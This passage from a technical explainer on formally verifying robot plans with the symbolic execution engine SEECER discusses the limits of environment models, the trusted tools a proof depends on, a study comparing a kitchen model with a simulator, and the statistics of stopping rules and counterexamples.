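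An unrestricted second person is even worse for a household robot, because someone could always put an object down between the robot's last look and its next movement, so every plan that places anything would fail. The modeller has to limit the person, for example by assuming that nobody reaches onto the table during the last two seconds. Something outside the plan, such as a separate safety sensor, then has to make that assumption true.

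### Harm that no assertion mentions

The assertions for the Shelf Filling plan include requirements that each object end up in the right row and that no two objects share a place. A robot can meet both requirements and still spill milk on the shelf by laying an open carton on its side.

Nobody could simply add the missing assertion, "the carton is upright", because the environment description has variables for an object's place but apparently none for its orientation or contents. A proof can rule out only the kinds of harm that the model's variables can describe. People who know the workplace should therefore list the assertions before the modeller decides what to leave out.

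### The parts one has to trust

Even if the bounds, assumptions and assertions are right, a mistake in the tools can invalidate the proof. There are four parts to consider:

- **The mock** has to treat the plan as the real `perform` would. Suppose the mock returns `nil` when a search finds no cup, but the real search throws a failure. The proof then covers a branch that the robot never takes, and the real plan crashes.
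- **The compiler** has to preserve the plan's meaning. Two Lisp compilers may round decimal numbers differently, for instance, so that a comparison comes out the other way on the robot.
- **The engine** has to follow every instruction correctly and may drop a path only if that is justified.
- **The solver** must never answer "unsatisfiable" if a solution exists. One wrong answer of this kind can make the engine skip a branch or pass a faulty assertion.

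Rounding can make the proof differ from the robot's behavior even when the engine has no bug in the usual sense. SEECER's symbolic real numbers follow exact arithmetic, so eight steps of 0.1 add up to 0.8. The same sum in double precision, a common format for decimal numbers, is 0.7999999999999999. If the plan then tests whether the sum is at least 0.8, the test passes in the proof but fails on a robot that uses double precision, so the robot takes a different branch from the one in the proof.

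The cache that SEECER uses for plans with failing actions is another example. Meywerk combines the hashes of a state's entries with XOR, so the result does not depend on the order of the entries, and two equal entries cancel out. Unless an entry's hash also depends on where the entry is stored, the state in which a robot holds a cup in its left hand and a bowl in its right has the same hash as the state with the objects swapped. If the engine relied on the hash alone, it would drop one of the two states without exploring it.

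Researchers can shorten this list, for example by proving the engine itself correct. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) proves that if the symbolic rules can lead from one state to another, the engine will eventually reach the second state. The proof relies on the engine adding new states to the end of its task list and on each state having at most two successors, so that every state is eventually processed. A depth-first engine such as SEECER is guaranteed to reach every such state only on finite trees.

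An easy precaution against solver errors is to repeat the queries with a different solver. Some solvers can also print a step-by-step proof of each "unsatisfiable" result, which a much simpler program can check.

No such technique exists for the mock, because the mock has to match the world, which has no formal definition to compare it with. The next best option is to compare the mock with something more detailed.

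### Testing a kitchen model against a simulator

In a 2022 study on debugging environment models, Meywerk and colleagues compared their kitchen model of 59 logical sentences with CRAM's fast simulator. The comparison is difficult because the model divides the kitchen into regions while the simulator uses exact coordinates, so each model state corresponds to infinitely many simulator states.

Their method repeats the following steps:

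1. SEECER searches for a path on which something of interest happens in the model, such as the robot driving to a position and arriving there. It returns the initial state and the list of actions.
2. The program picks random coordinates for the robot and the objects within the regions of that initial state.
3. The simulator performs the same actions from these coordinates.
4. The program converts the final coordinates back into regions. If they differ from the final state in the model, it has found a mismatch and stops.
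5. Otherwise, it calculates how confident it can be that no coordinates in these regions would cause a mismatch. Below 99 percent, it picks new coordinates. At 99 percent, SEECER continues with another path.

In the first of the three plans, the robot sets a table with a bowl, cereal, milk and a spoon, and has to search three drawers for the spoon. The second plan involves only the bowl and the spoon. In the third, the spoon may be anywhere in a drawer, including the far corners, so the robot looks from several positions close together.

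The study found three mismatches:

- **Dropped objects.** In the simulator, an object sometimes slipped out of the gripper while the robot was driving. In the model, driving changes only the robot's position, so the object always stays in the gripper.
- **An open drawer.** The second plan closes each drawer that doesn't contain the spoon but leaves the last one open. In the simulator, the open drawer sometimes blocked the robot's way to its next position. The model had no rule about blocked paths.
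- **Regions that were too coarse.** All the positions from which the robot looks into a drawer belong to the same region, and according to the model, it can see and grasp the spoon from anywhere in that region. In the simulator, a small change of position decided whether it could.

In all three cases, the modelled kitchen was easier for the robot than the simulated one. Such errors are dangerous because they can produce a proof for a plan that fails. But the method was also likely to find them, since SEECER looked for paths on which driving or grasping succeeded in the model. The study gives little indication of how often the model rules out actions that would work.

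These mismatches with the simulator don't refute any published safety proof, because Meywerk and colleagues don't report that SEECER had proved these plans safe before the comparison. A mismatch could also come from an error in the simulator, though they expect this to be rare. The comparison also depends heavily on the simulator's details. The simulator detected the open drawer only because it checks for a free path before it moves the robot. Without that check, it would have made the same error as the model.

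The drawer also exposed a flaw in the plan itself, which should close the drawer even after finding the spoon. Meywerk and colleagues corrected the second plan and the model and ran the comparison again:

| Plan | Paths examined | Simulations | Time in the simulator | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the table | 1 | 12 | 273 s | yes |
| Bowl and spoon | 2 | 11 | 197 s | yes |
| Looking into drawers | 1 | 1 | 22 s | yes |
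| Bowl and spoon, corrected | 3 | 20 | 289 s | no |

For the table-setting plan, the first eleven simulations matched the model and the twelfth didn't. Someone who had stopped after ten would have reported a match.

### Where the 99 percent comes from

No number of simulations can cover infinitely many coordinates, so the method needs a rule for when to stop. Meywerk and colleagues treat the whole series of actions as a formula that turns initial coordinates into final ones. Each final coordinate *y* is a weighted sum of the initial coordinates *x*₁ to *x*ₙ plus a random error:

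*y* = *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ + *ε*

The program estimates the weights from the simulations so far, by choosing the ones that make the squared errors as small as possible. It then calculates the lowest and highest value that *y* could take for any starting point in the given regions, and adds a margin of

*Z* · *σ* / √*s*

on both sides, where *σ* measures the remaining error, *s* is the number of simulations, and *Z* grows with the desired confidence. If the whole interval lies in the expected region for every final coordinate, the program stops sampling. To reach a joint confidence *C* for *n* coordinates, it uses the *n*th root of *C* for each one.

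In their worked example, a robot starts between 0 and 1 on a line, fetches a box from between 1 and 2, and should put it down between 0 and 1. After four simulations, the estimated weights are 0.9 for the robot's starting position and −0.1 for the box's, and *σ* is 0.3. For a confidence of 95 percent, *Z* is about 2.24. The interval for the box's final position is then:

- lower end: 0 · 0.9 − 2 · 0.1 − 2.24 · 0.3 / 2 = −0.536
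- upper end: 1 · 0.9 − 1 · 0.1 + 2.24 · 0.3 / 2 = 1.136

This goes beyond the region on both sides, so the program needs more simulations. More simulations will help only if they also change the weights, because the interval starts at −0.2 even without the margin.

The calculation requires that the final coordinates depend linearly on the initial ones, that the errors follow a normal distribution, that the coordinates are independent of each other, and that the regions are rectangles or boxes. Household accidents fit these assumptions badly because they cause abrupt changes that a weighted sum can't describe. For example, an open drawer either blocks the robot or doesn't, and an object that slips from the gripper lands somewhere else altogether.

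Another problem is that the margin is divided by √*s*, so it shrinks with every simulation. This is right for the average final position, but single runs still scatter as widely as before, and one bad run is enough to cause a mismatch.

For one path of the second plan, the program reached 99 percent confidence after seven simulations. Without the straight-line assumption, seven runs with no mismatch are weak evidence. If a tenth of the possible starting points led to a mismatch, seven chosen at random would miss all of them 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Ruling out a mismatch rate of one in ten with 99 percent confidence would take 44 clean runs. Stopping was right here, because according to Meywerk and colleagues the mismatch they found on the next path couldn't have occurred on this one. But the 99 percent depends mostly on the assumptions and only slightly on the seven runs.

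Meywerk and colleagues call their method correct but not complete. Every mismatch it reports is a real difference between model and simulator, but a search that finds none gives only a probability that none exist. They also note that a modeller needn't repair every mismatch, since a more detailed model takes longer to reason about. The modeller can instead keep a list of known mismatches and check each proof against it.

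### Learning where the regions end

The spoon could be seen and reached from some positions in its region but not others, so the region's boundary was in the wrong place. Meywerk proposes learning such boundaries from examples. The method takes situations labelled "works" or "doesn't work" and produces a linear arithmetic formula that separates them, which an SMT solver can use directly.

Finding the whole formula at once is slow, so Meywerk's learner first sorts the negative examples into groups of similar cases. For each group, it looks for one condition that excludes the entire group and allows every positive example. It then joins these conditions with "and".

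The tests used 750 randomly generated formulas, with 1,000 examples for each and a 30-minute limit. With one linear constraint per condition, the previous method ran out of time on formulas with five or more conditions. The faster of Meywerk's two versions finished every formula, up to 25 conditions. The slower version correctly classified more than 95 percent of new examples for formulas with up to seven conditions.

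Meywerk left use on robot data to future work. Even on such data, a boundary that is right for 95 percent of positions is wrong for the other 5 percent, and a proof that uses the boundary would assume it is right for every position.

### Replaying a counterexample, doubting a proof

An agent running the faulty Column-wise Plan, with the missing "not", dies in a dungeon with the Wumpus in (1,0). A programmer can confirm this without trusting the solver or the engine by putting the Wumpus in (1,0), running the plan with ordinary numbers, and watching the agent walk into it. If the model has free choices, such as whether the agent misses a breeze, the counterexample has to include their values, since the same dungeon may be harmless when the agent perceives the breeze.

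A counterexample also covers more than one bad case. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* points out that the constraints on a failing path implicitly describe all the inputs that fail there. A programmer can use them to see whether the bug depends on one unusual arrangement or affects a whole column.

A counterexample is harder to replay outside the model if the model uses regions. A region such as "the far left of the shelf" contains infinitely many positions, and the robot may fail from some and succeed from others, so the tester has to try several, as in the kitchen study. If the robot succeeds from every position tried, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the model, which is also useful to know.

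Nobody can replay a proof in this way. Running the plan in every arrangement of a small dungeon would confirm SEECER's result for the model, but this is impossible for a cup on a table, which has infinitely many possible positions. No finite number of runs on a real robot can confirm that the result holds outside the model. After 299 random runs without an accident, we can be 95 percent confident that the accident rate is below one in a hundred runs. That bound is useful, but a robot that works all day could still have an accident every week.

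A false proof is also harder to notice than a false counterexample. A programmer might spend an afternoon on a false counterexample, and usually ends up with a better model. A false proof looks exactly like a true one, so the error is found only if somebody examines the model, compares it with a simulator, or has to explain an accident.
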